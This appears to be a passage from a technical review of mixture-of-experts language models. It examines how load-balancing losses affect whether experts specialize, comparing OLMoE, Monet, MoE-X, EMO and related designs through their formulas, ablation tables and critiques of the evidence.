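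The neuron study also compares OLMoE's checkpoints during training. From one checkpoint to the next, the ranking of experts by importance hardly changed (a median correlation of 0.990), while the ranking of neurons changed more (0.939). Between the earliest and latest pretraining checkpoints, the correlation for neurons was only 0.337. OLMoE's routing settled early, but the importance of neurons within its experts kept changing, so a label from an early checkpoint could be out of date by the end of training.

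### Experts that every domain uses

Experts might not specialize by subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that a small group of experts, which they call a standing committee, receives most of the routing weight in every domain. They studied OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MMLU, grouping its 57 subjects into nine domains.

For each domain, they averaged the router's probabilities over the questions and took the $k$ experts with the highest averages, where $k$ is the number the model runs per token. The overlap between two domains (shared experts divided by experts in either set) averaged 0.87 in all three models. In OLMoE, two domains therefore share about seven and a half of their top eight experts on average. The lowest overlap in any layer or pair of domains was 0.80 in OLMoE and 0.53 in Qwen3.

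A committee member must be in the top $k$ for at least eight of the nine domains, and its average rank must be high and stable. The researchers conclude from the tokens involved that committee members handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while other experts handle domain knowledge. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also had a committee, even though its two shared experts process every token and should make one unnecessary.

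The main weakness of this evidence is that, by default, the researchers recorded the router's probabilities only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, so the committee may consist of experts that respond to the position just before an answer. The 60% overlap between solutions to different mathematics problems shows a similar difficulty, since texts in the same format can share many experts for reasons unrelated to their content.

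Balanced training also makes it unlikely that a committee would run on every token. If the same eight experts in OLMoE processed everything, each would carry eight times the average load, and the balancing loss would strongly penalize this. A committee that runs mainly at the ends of questions would add very little to its experts' load, because those tokens are rare in training text.

The neuron study provides a check because it adds up contributions over all tokens of a text, not only the last. It found experts enriched for every type in every layer it examined, which would not happen if every domain relied on the same few experts in the same way. Some experts could still form a committee that serves every domain while others prefer a few. But the 87% overlap at the last token may come from the shared question format, and ruling that out would require measurements over whole documents.

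### No study here varies the balancing

Wang and colleagues suggest that balancing losses work against a model's natural tendency to form a committee, and Lasy and colleagues suggest that balancing helps cause mixed experts. These two studies, Herbst and colleagues' study, and the neuron study all analyze finished models or saved checkpoints. None of them involved training a model with different balancing, so they can describe the mixing but not identify its cause.

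Equal load could explain some of this mixing. If text consisted of 20 separate families of concepts with Zipf frequencies, only the two most common would each be large enough to fill whole experts in OLMoE. They could fill 25 of the 64 experts, and the other 39 would have to combine families. But the combined families could be related, so equal load doesn't explain why spices end up with preprocessor directives.

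Comparing the released models doesn't isolate the cause either. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the highest label scores in Herbst and colleagues' study, and they attribute this to its sparser routing, which runs a smaller fraction of its experts on each token. But Qwen3 was also trained with a balancing loss over the global batch, which could have made its experts more coherent, and the models differ in training data and size.

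The direct test would apply the cluster count to pairs of models that differ only in balancing, such as Qiu and colleagues' models with narrow and wide windows. If experts trained with a wide window still drew their latents from about 11 clusters, narrow balancing would be an unlikely cause, and interference would become the stronger explanation. Removing the balancing loss would not be a useful comparison if routing collapsed as it did in OLMoE's ablation.

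## Interpretable architectures that keep a push toward uniform use

Some researchers design models whose experts or neurons people can interpret directly, instead of analyzing an ordinary model after training. Most of these designs have kept a balancing loss and added something meant to make the experts or neurons more distinct.

### Many experts from few parts

When a layer has far more experts than there are concepts, equal use forces only a small fraction of the experts to be mixed. But hundreds of thousands of separate networks would take too much memory. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, get 262,144 experts per layer by combining two sets of 512 parts. In one version of the design, the first set consists of bottom layers $U_i$, which turn the hidden state into a few neurons, and the second of top layers $V_j$, which turn those neurons into an output. Any bottom layer can join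 any top layer, so there are 512 × 512 combined experts. Leaving out constant terms, expert $(i,j)$ computes

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, each combined expert has 16 neurons. Another version of Monet splits each expert into a left and a right half instead, and it scores better on benchmarks.

The router chooses bottom layers and top layers separately. Suppose it picks bottom layers 1 and 2 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and top layers 1 and 2 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The weight of a combined expert is the product of its parts' weights, so experts (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2) get 0.42, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.12. The router cannot pick (1,1) and (2,2) without also picking (1,2) and (2,1), because they use the same layers. The 1.4-billion-parameter model partly overcomes this limit by routing each token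 eight times with separate routers, called heads, and adding the results.

Monet computes all 1,024 parts for every token and multiplies the ones the router did not choose by zero. Uneven use therefore adds no processor time, and the remaining reason to balance is to keep parts from going unused.

### Even over all tokens, confident on each one

Park and colleagues train Monet with two extra losses, which share one weight. Let $n = 512$ be the number of parts in a set, let $g^1_i$ and $g^2_j$ be the router's weights for one token, and let $P^1_i$ and $P^2_j$ be the averages of those weights over many tokens. For one head, the uniformity loss is

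$$L_{\text{unif}} = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P^1_i \;-\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P^2_j .$$

The paper's formula omits the average over tokens, but the loss must include it, because most weights on any single token are zero and have no logarithm. The loss has its minimum, $\log 512 \approx 6.24$, when the router uses all parts equally.

Differentiating the uniformity loss shows that the total push on a part's scores over a batch stays about the same however small the part's average weight, as long as the router still picks the part for some tokens. By contrast, under the usual balancing loss, the push on an expert's scores shrinks along with the expert's probability.

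The ambiguity loss rewards confident routing. For one token and one head, it is

$$L_{\text{amb}} = \tfrac12\big(1-\max_i g^1_i\big) + \tfrac12\big(1-\max_j g^2_j\big).$$

It is zero if the router gives all the weight to one part in each set, and 0.5 if it splits the weight evenly between two. Together, the two losses favor a router that concentrates its weight for each token while using all parts equally overall. Guo and colleagues combined balancing with their variance loss for much the same purpose. But neither of Monet's losses refers to concepts. A router that assigned parts by a token's position in the batch could satisfy both, just as such a router satisfies the coupling loss of Hu and colleagues.

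Park and colleagues tested the 1.4-billion-parameter model with three weights and with neither loss. The table converts their uniformity values into a rough effective number of parts, using an approximation that holds when the unevenness is mild.

| Weight of both losses | Uniformity loss | Effective number of parts, out of 512 | Average weight of the top part | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
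| 0 | 6.433 | about 370 | 0.39 | 50.5% |
| 0.0002 | 6.347 | about 420 | 0.42 | 50.5% |
| 0.001 | 6.280 | about 470 | 0.50 | 51.0% |
| 0.005 | 6.262 | about 490 | 0.74 | 50.2% |

Use of the parts became more even as routing became more confident, so the two goals did not conflict here. The benchmark averages differ by less than a point, which is too little to show that any of the weights is better.

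The top row is the most surprising because the parts did not collapse even without a balancing loss. In the first layer of OLMoE's unbalanced test model, by contrast, one or two experts took nearly all the tokens. One likely reason for the difference is that Monet applies batch normalization to the router's scores. Park and colleagues use it to estimate which scores would make the top $k$ without sorting them, but batch normalization ordinarily also gives each part's scores the same average and spread over a batch, so every part passes a fixed threshold on a similar share of tokens. If Monet's version works this way, the run without a balancing loss was still partly balanced.

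The table doesn't show the effect of each loss separately, because Park and colleagues changed both weights together. It also lists only benchmark scores and the losses. Park and colleagues did not check whether the experts in the four runs were equally easy to label.

### Equal use of parts doesn't force equal use of experts

The uniformity loss applies to the parts, not to the combined experts. For example, a layer with two bottom layers and two top layers has four combined experts. Suppose half of the tokens use bottom layer 1 with top layer 1, and the other half use bottom layer 2 with top layer 2. Each part then handles half of the tokens, so the uniformity loss is at its minimum, but experts (1,2) and (2,1) never run.

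| Pattern | (1,1) | (1,2) | (2,1) | (2,2) | Share of each part | Effective number of combined experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even use | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 4 |
| Matching pairs only | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| Four unequal concepts | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 2.9 |

In a full Monet layer, the matching pattern would use 512 of the 262,144 combined experts, or 0.2%, and could still minimize both losses. Using so few combinations would probably make predictions worse, so the main training loss should discourage this extreme.

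The last row of the table suggests why this loophole could be useful. Its four concepts differ fourfold in frequency, yet each has its own combined expert and the parts are balanced. Four ordinary experts with equal loads would each need 25% of the tokens, so neither of the two concepts at 10% could fill an expert, and at least two experts would mix concepts. Balancing the parts sets no minimum load for a combined expert, but it limits the load to the equal share of each part, which in Monet is about 0.2% of one head's routing weight. A concept more common than that has to spread over several combinations.

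The parts that make up a Monet expert mix concepts. In the last row, bottom layer 1 processes one concept at 40% and another at 10%, and its weights train on both. The concept can be identified from the pair of parts but not from either part alone. An ordinary layer does something similar when it gives each concept its own set of four mixed experts, but Monet calls the whole combination an expert.

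The uniformity values describe only the parts, so they don't show how many of the combined experts a trained Monet uses. The project's code page, dmis-lab's *Monet* (2024), offers some evidence, but only from a sample run on one phrase, "City and County of San Francisco". It counts a combined expert as active if its weights over the eight heads add up to more than 0.01. The word "of" activated 11 experts and "County" activated 102, with an average of 55 over the seven tokens. If 55 were typical and all experts were used equally, each would be active on about one token in 4,700, compared with one in eight for OLMoE. Many fairly narrow concepts occur at least once in 4,700 tokens.

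### What happened when the researchers deleted Monet's experts

Park and colleagues show several experts that each seem to respond to a single concept. One responds to chemical formulas and another to the names of U.S. states. Two respond to the letters "Bay", one in place names such as "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian", so these experts aren't merely detecting a token. But the examples are hand-picked and list the tokens with the highest routing weights, so they don't show how common such experts are.

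Deleting experts gives better evidence. Park and colleagues sorted the subjects of the MMLU test into 14 domains and labeled an expert as specialized if its routing weight for one domain was at least twice its weight for any other. They then deleted each domain's experts in turn and retested the model. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points in the matching domain and about 0.2 points in the other 13. The drop was 5.5 points for chemistry but only 0.8 for law. These drops look small partly because the model gets only about 35% of MMLU questions right, and guessing would get 25%. Deleting a domain's experts removed about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing, so much of its knowledge of that domain must be outside those experts.

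The effect was larger in a version of Monet trained on code. Deleting the experts for one programming language cut the share of problems the model solved within 100 attempts by 9 to 31 percentage points in that language, and by an average of 0.6 to 1.8 points in the five others. Python had the largest drop, with only 3.6% of the experts deleted, and JavaScript had the smallest, with 11% deleted. The number of experts labeled with a language is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on them.

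In the MMLU experiment, about 32% of experts received a domain label. The rest, which Park and colleagues call generalists, may respond to grammar, to several domains or to very little. Specialization here means a two-to-one preference for a domain, so even a labeled expert could still process many other things.

Park and colleagues applied the same two-to-one test to OLMoE and found no specialized experts. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of balancing, since both models' training included a balancing loss. Each OLMoE expert processes so much of the text that it would be unlikely to pass with or without the loss.

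Monet performs slightly worse than an ordinary model. With five worked examples in the prompt, the better version of the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet model averaged 51.0% on the eight benchmarks, compared with 51.8% for an ordinary model of similar size trained on the same data. At around 4 billion parameters, Monet scored 55.0% and the ordinary model 56.7%.

### Routing to the expert with the fewest active neurons

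MoE-X, by contrast, is designed to make the neurons easy to interpret, rather than the experts. Yang and colleagues treat a mixture-of-experts layer as one very wide network. If expert $j$ has mixing weight $\omega_j$ and neuron activations $z^{(j)}$, the wide network's activations are the values $\omega_j z^{(j)}$ from all experts, placed side by side. Most of them are zero because most experts don't run. In earlier tests, they had found that wider networks with fewer active neurons were easier to interpret, so they also tried to reduce the number of active neurons in each expert.

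They made two changes. The experts use ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero, instead of the usual GELU, which leaves nearly every neuron slightly active. The router also sends each token to the experts that it predicts will have the fewest active neurons. Counting the active neurons would mean running every expert, so the router estimates the number from the experts' weights. If an expert's $D$ neurons receive inputs that follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, the expected number of active neurons is

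$$D\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, a ratio of −1 predicts about 325 active neurons and a ratio of −0.5 predicts about 632, so the router would prefer the expert with the ratio of −1.

A low count of active neurons doesn't guarantee that an expert suits the token. The few active neurons might match the token precisely, or the expert might have nothing relevant to it. Training has to ensure that an expert chosen for its sparse activation is also useful for the token.

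MoE-X keeps the usual balancing loss at a weight of 0.001, a tenth of OLMoE's 0.01. Its router has no weights of its own and computes scores from the experts' input weights, so the balancing loss changes those weights. The loss lowers an overused expert's score by making that expert's neurons more likely to be active. For popular experts, balancing therefore works against the sparsity that the design is meant to encourage, though the effect may be negligible at this small a loss weight.

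### Chess as a test of readable neurons

Yang and colleagues tested the design on chess, where the correct concepts are known. They trained small models to predict the next character in written records of games, then checked whether neurons tracked 768 properties of the board, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. The coverage score is the average, over all properties, of the F1 score of the neuron that best detects each one. The reconstruction score measures how well the whole board can be recovered using only neurons that detect a property with at least 95% precision.

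The mixtures in the table include Monet and a standard mixture labeled Switch, which uses a linear router. The Switch and MoE-X models each have eight experts and run two per token. All the models have the same number of active parameters.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, bottom and top layers | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, left and right halves | 0.283 | 0.482 |
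| Switch | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X scores clearly higher than Switch on reconstruction but barely higher on coverage. Changing one feature at a time shows where the gain comes from.

| Activation function | Router | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | linear | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| GELU | fewest active neurons | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| ReLU | linear | 0.418 | 0.829 |
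| ReLU | fewest active neurons | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Switching to ReLU alone accounts for 0.095 of the 0.106 gain in reconstruction, or about 90%, and the new router adds about 0.01. When the experts use ReLU, the router also reduces the number of active neurons from about 313 to 166 per token, but this further drop hardly improved the scores. So the result is stronger evidence about sparse neurons than about how the model divides tokens among experts.

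Even the gain over Switch may be partly due to how the models were initialized. Yang and colleagues started MoE-X from the weights of an ordinary trained network, reasoning that each expert sees only a fraction of the tokens and so needs more training. When they trained MoE-X from scratch, it scored 0.398 on coverage and 0.657 on reconstruction, both below Switch. They describe starting from trained weights only for MoE-X. If Switch didn't start that way too, the comparison is unfair to it. The ablation would be a better guide only if all four of its models had the same starting point.

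Monet did worse than the ordinary network on both measures. Yang and colleagues suspect that building experts from shared parts makes the experts' routing weights depend on one another. This is a drawback of the design, as the four-expert example showed, but the test is also hard for Monet. The test rewards single neurons that match a piece on a square, while Monet's claim is about combined experts in text, and the models tested were far smaller than Park and colleagues' own. Still, the result is a reason for caution about how far Monet's deletion results generalize. *A research bet on SAE like expert architectures*, a status report on work that builds on Monet, still presents built-in interpretability as a bet that might fail.

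### Readable neurons inside mixed experts

Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on web text. On one test set, the smaller MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.42 (lower is better), compared with 18.36 for Switch and 22.83 for an ordinary GPT-2 model with fewer active parameters. A larger MoE-X did better than its Switch counterpart on the same test set, 14.78 to 15.43. They tested interpretability by having a language model label 1,000 randomly chosen neurons and then predict from each label whether the neuron would activate on a passage. These predictions were about as accurate for the smaller MoE-X as for the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and more accurate for the larger MoE-X.

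The published labels show that a single expert can contain neurons for a mix of features. In the smaller model, expert 6 has one neuron for capital letters at the start of acronyms, one for parentheses around numbers and one for apostrophes in contractions. Expert 2 has neurons for times of day, hyphenated words and repeated punctuation marks. This is unsurprising, since each token goes to two of the eight experts, so under equal use each expert processes a quarter of all tokens. A plot of the neurons' input weights in the chess model shows clusters for only four of the eight experts, while the input weights in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model did not form meaningful clusters.

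MoE-X therefore avoids the conflict between equal use and single-concept experts. If each neuron responds to one concept, an expert can handle dozens of unrelated concepts and remain interpretable. Balancing should matter much less for this kind of interpretability, though Yang and colleagues didn't test that. According to the training appendix, every mixture model in the paper, including the baselines, uses a balancing weight of 0.001. This keeps the comparisons fair in one respect, but the experiments don't show what a heavier, lighter or missing balancing loss would do.

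### A mixture without a balancing loss

*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes a layer that needs no balancing loss, according to its implementation notes. Each expert is a single matrix $W_m$, and the layer adds up the experts' outputs with weights $a_m$, many of which are exactly zero. Storing a full matrix for each expert would be expensive, so in one version each expert is a mixture of $R$ building blocks that all experts share:

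$$W_m = \sum_{r=1}^{R} c_{rm}\, u_r v_r^{\top}.$$

Only the $R$ numbers $c_{1m}, \dots, c_{Rm}$ are specific to expert $m$. Every token trains the shared vectors $u_r$ and $v_r$, whichever experts it uses. This probably weakens the feedback behind collapse, because a neglected expert still benefits from improvements in the shared vectors and has few numbers of its own to learn. A language model with 256 such experts per layer needs 57 million parameters in its feed-forward layers, compared with 14.5 billion if the experts were separate.

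Even without a balancing loss, normalization in the router can help balance the load. The image models apply batch normalization to the router's scores before turning them into weights, as Monet's router does. That would tend to give each expert a similar chance of use over a batch. The language models use layer normalization, which rescales the scores within one token and so shouldn't equalize how often the experts are used.

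To test specialization, the researchers added the layer to pretrained image models and fine-tuned them to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. With 32 experts, some handled unrelated classes, including one that processed pictures of alligators, limousines and a quilt. With 256, many experts processed pictures from a single class or a broader category.

They also deleted one expert at a time and measured the effect on each class. If $d$ lists the fraction of accuracy that each class lost, and $e$ is a list with a 1 for the worst-affected class and 0 for all others, an expert's polysemanticity score is $\lVert d - e\rVert$. The score is zero if deleting the expert removes all accuracy on one class and doesn't affect the others. In two pretrained models, the average score fell steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024.

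However, the score conflates how many classes depend on an expert with how much accuracy they lose without it. An expert that serves only one class but shares the work with other experts, so that deleting it lowers the class's accuracy by 10%, scores 0.9. An expert whose deletion eliminates all accuracy on two classes scores 1, which is barely worse. The average also leaves out experts whose deletion changes no class's accuracy, so it could improve even if many of the 1,024 experts did nothing.

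The counting argument predicts this trend. ImageNet's classes are about equally common, so 32 experts with equal loads must handle about 31 classes each, while 1,024 experts could handle about one each. Even without balancing, most classes would have to share one of the 32 experts with other classes. The experiment is good evidence that more experts help, but the conflict with balancing comes from classes of unequal frequency, which are almost absent from this data.

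For text, the evidence is only a set of examples. In a model the size of GPT-2, one expert responded most strongly to compound adjectives and another to operators for equality and comparison. The researchers note that experts do not always respond to a single concept. The model's validation loss was 2.893, slightly worse than an ordinary network's 2.876.

### Why none of these designs isolates balancing

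The multilinear mixture has no balancing loss and Monet has one, but comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of the loss, because they also differ in how they build experts, how many they have and what the researchers measured. Both probably get some balancing from normalization too. MoE-X holds the loss constant and Monet's ablation changes two losses at once, so those experiments don't isolate the effect either.

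Unlike OLMoE's unbalanced test model, Monet trained without the uniformity and ambiguity losses kept most of its parts in use and scored within half a point of the chosen setting. Researchers could therefore test whether balancing contributes to Monet's specialization by training versions with only the uniformity loss, only the ambiguity loss, both and neither, then deleting experts by domain in each. If the damage were equally selective in the versions without the uniformity loss, balancing would have little to do with the specialization.

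## Architectures that loosen or replace the demand for equal use

Monet and MoE-X change how experts are built but still encourage equal use. Other designs change the equal-use requirement itself, for example by allowing a range of loads or by limiting each document to some of the experts.

### A floor and a ceiling

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, use a balancing loss that is zero whenever every expert's mean routing probability $P_i$ lies between a floor and a ceiling:

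$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\max(0,\,P_{\min}-P_i)^2+\max(0,\,P_i-P_{\max})^2\Big].$$

The bandpass loss has a weight of 0.4. With 256 experts, uniform use would give each expert a 0.391% share. The floor is 0.05%, about an eighth of the uniform share, and the ceiling is 0.40%, or 1.02 times that share.

The floor looks generous, but the ceiling leaves little room to use it, because the probabilities have to add up to 100%. If $m$ experts sit at the floor and the rest at the ceiling, the total in percent is

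$$0.05\,m + 0.40\,(256-m) = 102.4 - 0.35\,m,$$

which is at least 100 only if $m \le 6$. A router that fully satisfies the loss can therefore have at most 6 of its 256 experts at the floor, and its effective number of experts is at least about 251. In practice the rule demands nearly equal use.

The small slack helps only concepts that almost fill a whole number of experts. In the eight-concept example, the third concept fell two tokens short of filling an expert. With the same floor and ceiling relative to uniform use, the third concept gets its own expert and the most common concept fills three. This raises the number of single-concept experts from three to five, but the other five concepts still have to share experts.

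A floor on each expert's load, with no ceiling, would allow far more unequal loads. With 128 experts and 10,000 concepts that follow Zipf's law, a floor at an eighth of the uniform share would let each of the 100 or so most common concepts have its own expert, compared with 13 under equal loads. The busiest expert would carry 13 times the average load, and the effective number of experts would be about 39. Ternovtsii and Bilak found that perplexity kept improving as they lowered the ceiling toward the uniform share, so a high ceiling would probably make predictions somewhat worse.

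The penalty as printed is also tiny. An expert at ten times the uniform share exceeds the ceiling by 3.5 percentage points, which gives a penalty of $0.4 \times 0.035^2 / 256$, or about 0.000002. Even if one expert received every token, the printed loss would add only 0.0016, while the usual balancing loss at a weight of 0.01 would add about 2.6. A term this small could hardly have changed the routing, yet the results depended on the ceiling, so the code probably scales the penalty up. It may measure use in multiples of the uniform share, which would multiply the penalty by $256^2$ and make it about 0.13 for an expert at ten times that share. The project's public code is a more reliable source for the scaling than the printed formula.

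The loss also acts on probabilities, not token counts, so an expert can stay above the floor without ever being in any token's top $k$. Microsoft's Sigma-MoE-Tiny similarly had uniform probabilities but very uneven loads.

### Fewer dead experts, but for several reasons

Ternovtsii and Bilak trained four-layer models on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text and report that dead experts fell from 30–32% to 0–6%. The drop can't be attributed to the loss alone. One of the two earlier models, with 30% dead experts, already used a bandpass loss with a different floor and ceiling. The later models also had smaller experts, and some ran more experts per token.

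A closer comparison used 128 experts per layer, with one expert per token at first and two later. It also varied whether the loss counted padding, the filler tokens that make sequences in a batch equally long. Padding made up about 24% of the batches.

| Loss | Padding | Dead experts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared coefficient of variation | counted | 12% | 13.40 |
| Squared coefficient of variation | ignored | 9% | 13.28 |
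| Bandpass | counted | 19% | 13.19 |
| Bandpass | ignored | 6% | 13.04 |

When padding was ignored, the bandpass loss saved 17 of 512 experts and lowered perplexity by 1.8%. When padding was counted, it left more experts dead than the older loss did. The two losses may have differed in strength as well as shape, since their printed formulas differ by a factor of millions for the same overloaded expert.

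The number of experts per token had a larger effect. With 256 experts per layer and the bandpass loss, 16% of experts were dead when training went from one to two experts per token, and none were dead when it went from two to four.

### Coherent experts, often for grammar

The main proposal is a router that people can inspect. Each expert has a vector called an anchor, and the expert's score for a token is the cosine similarity between the token's hidden state and the anchor, multiplied by a learned constant. To see why a token went to an expert, a person can look at what else lies close to that anchor.

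The cosine router did not produce more coherent experts than a linear router trained in the same way. The similarity in meaning among each expert's top 20 tokens, measured with a separate language model, averaged 0.362 and 0.361 for the two routers. Cosine routing had slightly worse perplexity than linear routing when training started with one expert per token (12.57 vs. 12.45) and slightly better perplexity when it started with two (12.52 vs. 12.57). Each comparison used three runs per router, with 256 experts per layer.

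Three commercial language models also rated every live expert from 1 to 10 for coherence, based on its ten most characteristic tokens. Cosine routing scored 0.12 to 0.18 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The raters classed 44–54% of experts as syntactic (handling things like punctuation, suffixes and function words), 18–37% as topic specialists, and the rest as mixed.

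The large syntactic share fits the counting argument, since word classes are more common than most topics. But a list of ten characteristic tokens reveals little about the rest of what an expert processes, and the passages that trigger an expert most strongly can also miss its other triggers. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the training recipe matters more than the type of router. However, they compared coherence only between models trained with the bandpass loss, so their results don't show whether the loss itself makes experts purer. Separating its effect from the rest of the recipe would require the same ratings for models trained with the older loss.

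The loss takes almost no compute. The cosine router needs about three times the arithmetic of a linear one, and with 256 experts, training ran at 1.0 to 1.9 steps per second, compared with 1.8 to 1.9 for the linear router.

### A pool of experts for each document

*EMO* lets experts be used very unevenly within a document and balances their use only across many documents. Each layer has 128 experts. One is shared by every token, and the router chooses among the other 127. Each layer processes a training document as follows.

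1. The router computes its probabilities for every token and averages them over the document.
2. The $d$ experts with the highest averages become the document's pool.
3. Each token picks its top experts from the pool only, and the layer rescales their probabilities to add up to one.

The pool size $d$ is drawn at random for each document, from 8 to all 127 experts. With $d$ fixed at 32, the model worked well with 32 experts but worse with other numbers.

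The method keeps the usual balancing loss but gives it a weight of 0.1, ten times OLMoE's. If the loss were computed over a single document that uses a pool of 32 experts evenly, it would be about 4 before weighting, instead of 1, and would push tokens out of the pool. The researchers therefore use large-batch balancing, which lets the pools of different documents balance out.

This lets a domain concentrate on a few experts, but not every domain can have its own. The 127 experts make only 15 separate pools of eight, and under equal use each pool would have to process about 6% of all text. Domains rarer than that have to share experts.

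Because the pool depends on the whole document, it also carries some information about later words during training. This leak is at most 127 bits per layer for an entire document, compared with more than five bits per layer per token in the earlier expert-choice example.

### How well the pools work alone

The model has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active per token. The researchers trained it on a trillion tokens and trained a standard mixture-of-experts model on the same data for comparison. The table gives scores for the full models.

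| Model | Nine multiple-choice tests | Five generation tests | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.9 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| Document pools | 63.1 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |

They describe the two as matching, but the model with pools scores 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four of the five measures. It also scored lower on the same four in smaller runs on 130 billion tokens, so the pools probably reduce quality slightly.

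The advantage appears when most of the experts are removed. For each subject, the researchers ranked experts by their average routing probability on a few example questions, kept the top ones in each layer and deleted the rest. With a quarter of the experts left, scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro fell by about 1 point, compared with about 10 for the standard model. With an eighth left, they fell by about 3 points, compared with about 15.

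They also added the pools to the standard model, but only for a final 50 billion tokens of training. The table gives MMLU accuracy, where guessing would score 25%.

| Experts kept per layer | Pools throughout training | Pools only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

Adding the pools late gave a good part of the benefit. This is somewhat surprising because OLMoE's routing settled early, and it suggests that developers can still reorganize experts near the end of training.

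It matters which experts remain. With randomly chosen subsets, performance dropped quickly to the level of guessing as the subsets shrank. So training with random pool sizes did not simply teach the model to cope with missing experts, whichever ones they were.

The subset results show that a domain's experts are enough for that domain, but not that other experts lack the same knowledge. The researchers suggest that a developer could switch off the experts for spam or for risky biomedical knowledge. Showing that this works would require deleting a domain's experts and finding that the model loses the ability, which is closer to what Monet's developers tested.

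Subsets also did poorly on MMLU's "other" category, a catch-all for miscellaneous subjects. Subsets of 32 and 8 experts did worse there than models of the same size trained from scratch, but matched or beat such models on specific subjects. The researchers leave this category out of their averages because it doesn't represent a specific task, and they take the poor results as evidence that abilities are localized.

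### What the pools correspond to

To see what the routing had learned, the researchers took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and grouped the tokens into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. An AI tool then described each cluster. Clusters from the model with pools included health and medicine, US politics, and reviews of films, music and books. Clusters from the standard model included prepositions, proper names and definite articles.

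Some of this difference is built in, because the training rule makes tokens of one document use the same experts. But the rule doesn't require similar documents, such as two film reviews, to share a pool, so their grouping is a real finding. The same grouping also appeared in 20 million web documents that other researchers had sorted into 24 domains. In the later layers, the cosine similarity between two domains' average expert use was above 0.6 for most pairs in the standard model, and below 0.4 in the model with pools.

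The researchers list balancing over micro-batches among the outdated features of OLMoE that their own models drop, so the standard model apparently also balanced over a wide window. Its clusters still followed word classes. Qiu and colleagues found that a wide window made experts favor certain domains, but a wide window alone evidently doesn't make routing depend mainly on domain.

*EMO* doesn't report how many domains each expert serves. The interpretable unit in this design is the group of experts, and the clusters describe patterns over all the experts in a layer, so one expert could belong to the pools for film reviews, recipes and tax law.

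### Balance between groups and within them

*Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov, 2026) divides the experts into groups, one per GPU, and makes every token use the same number of experts from each group, so the groups have exactly equal loads whatever the text contains. In the paper's largest model, each token uses two experts from each of four groups of 16.

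Requiring two experts from each group limits how experts can divide the work. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 experts out of 64, but only about 207 million follow this rule, so it removes 95% of the combinations. No domain can have a group to itself, because every group processes every token.

They keep the usual balancing loss and add two terms. With $\pi_i$ the router's probability for expert $i$ on one token, the within-group term is $-0.1\sum_i \pi_i^2$ over all experts, which rewards a decisive router. The between-group term is $+0.05\sum_i \pi_i^2$ over the chosen experts only, and its purpose is to spread probability across the groups. Together they give

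$$-0.05\sum_{\text{chosen}}\pi_i^2 \;-\; 0.1\sum_{\text{not chosen}}\pi_i^2 .$$

So at these weights the sum still rewards concentration on the chosen experts, but only half as strongly as the within-group term alone. Only the usual loss and a small correction for experts with persistently high scores respond to how common a concept is. The two terms can't, because their formulas don't refer to groups or compare one token with another.

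Molodtsov and colleagues tested each part on a model with 1 billion parameters and eight experts in four pairs, trained on 49 billion tokens. Load variation is the coefficient of variation of the experts' loads, so a lower value means more equal loads.

| Added to ordinary grouped routing | Published perplexity | Load variation |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2.977 | 0.25 |
| within-group term | 2.960 | 0.27 |
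| between-group term | 2.972 | 0.21 |
| both terms | 2.950 | 0.23 |
| both terms and the score correction | 2.947 | 0.23 |

The published values are probably losses, the logarithm of perplexity, because a perplexity of 3 on web text is implausibly low for a model this size. If so, the full method lowers perplexity by about 3%. The within-group term gave most of the gain and made loads slightly less equal. Results varied by around 0.02 between repeated runs, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

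The larger test compared versions of OLMoE trained with and without the method on 58.5 billion tokens. The method lowered average perplexity over 11 text sources by 5.6%. It also lowered load variation from 0.257 to 0.153, which implies that the effective number of experts rose from 60 to 62.5 out of 64. The method therefore leads to more equal use of experts than standard training, even though its stated purpose is to reconcile balance with specialization.

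Grouping also shortened the forward pass of the 1-billion-parameter model from 48.0 to 42.3 milliseconds, mainly because the GPUs spent less time waiting for one another. However, the added terms and score correction made each training step about 5% slower than with ordinary grouped routing.

The evidence on specialization is limited. The average similarity between the outputs of different experts fell from 0.609 to 0.584, a small drop compared with the spread among experts. On images, attention maps show one group focusing on hands and another on light-colored objects. Molodtsov and colleagues didn't measure whether any expert handles a single concept.

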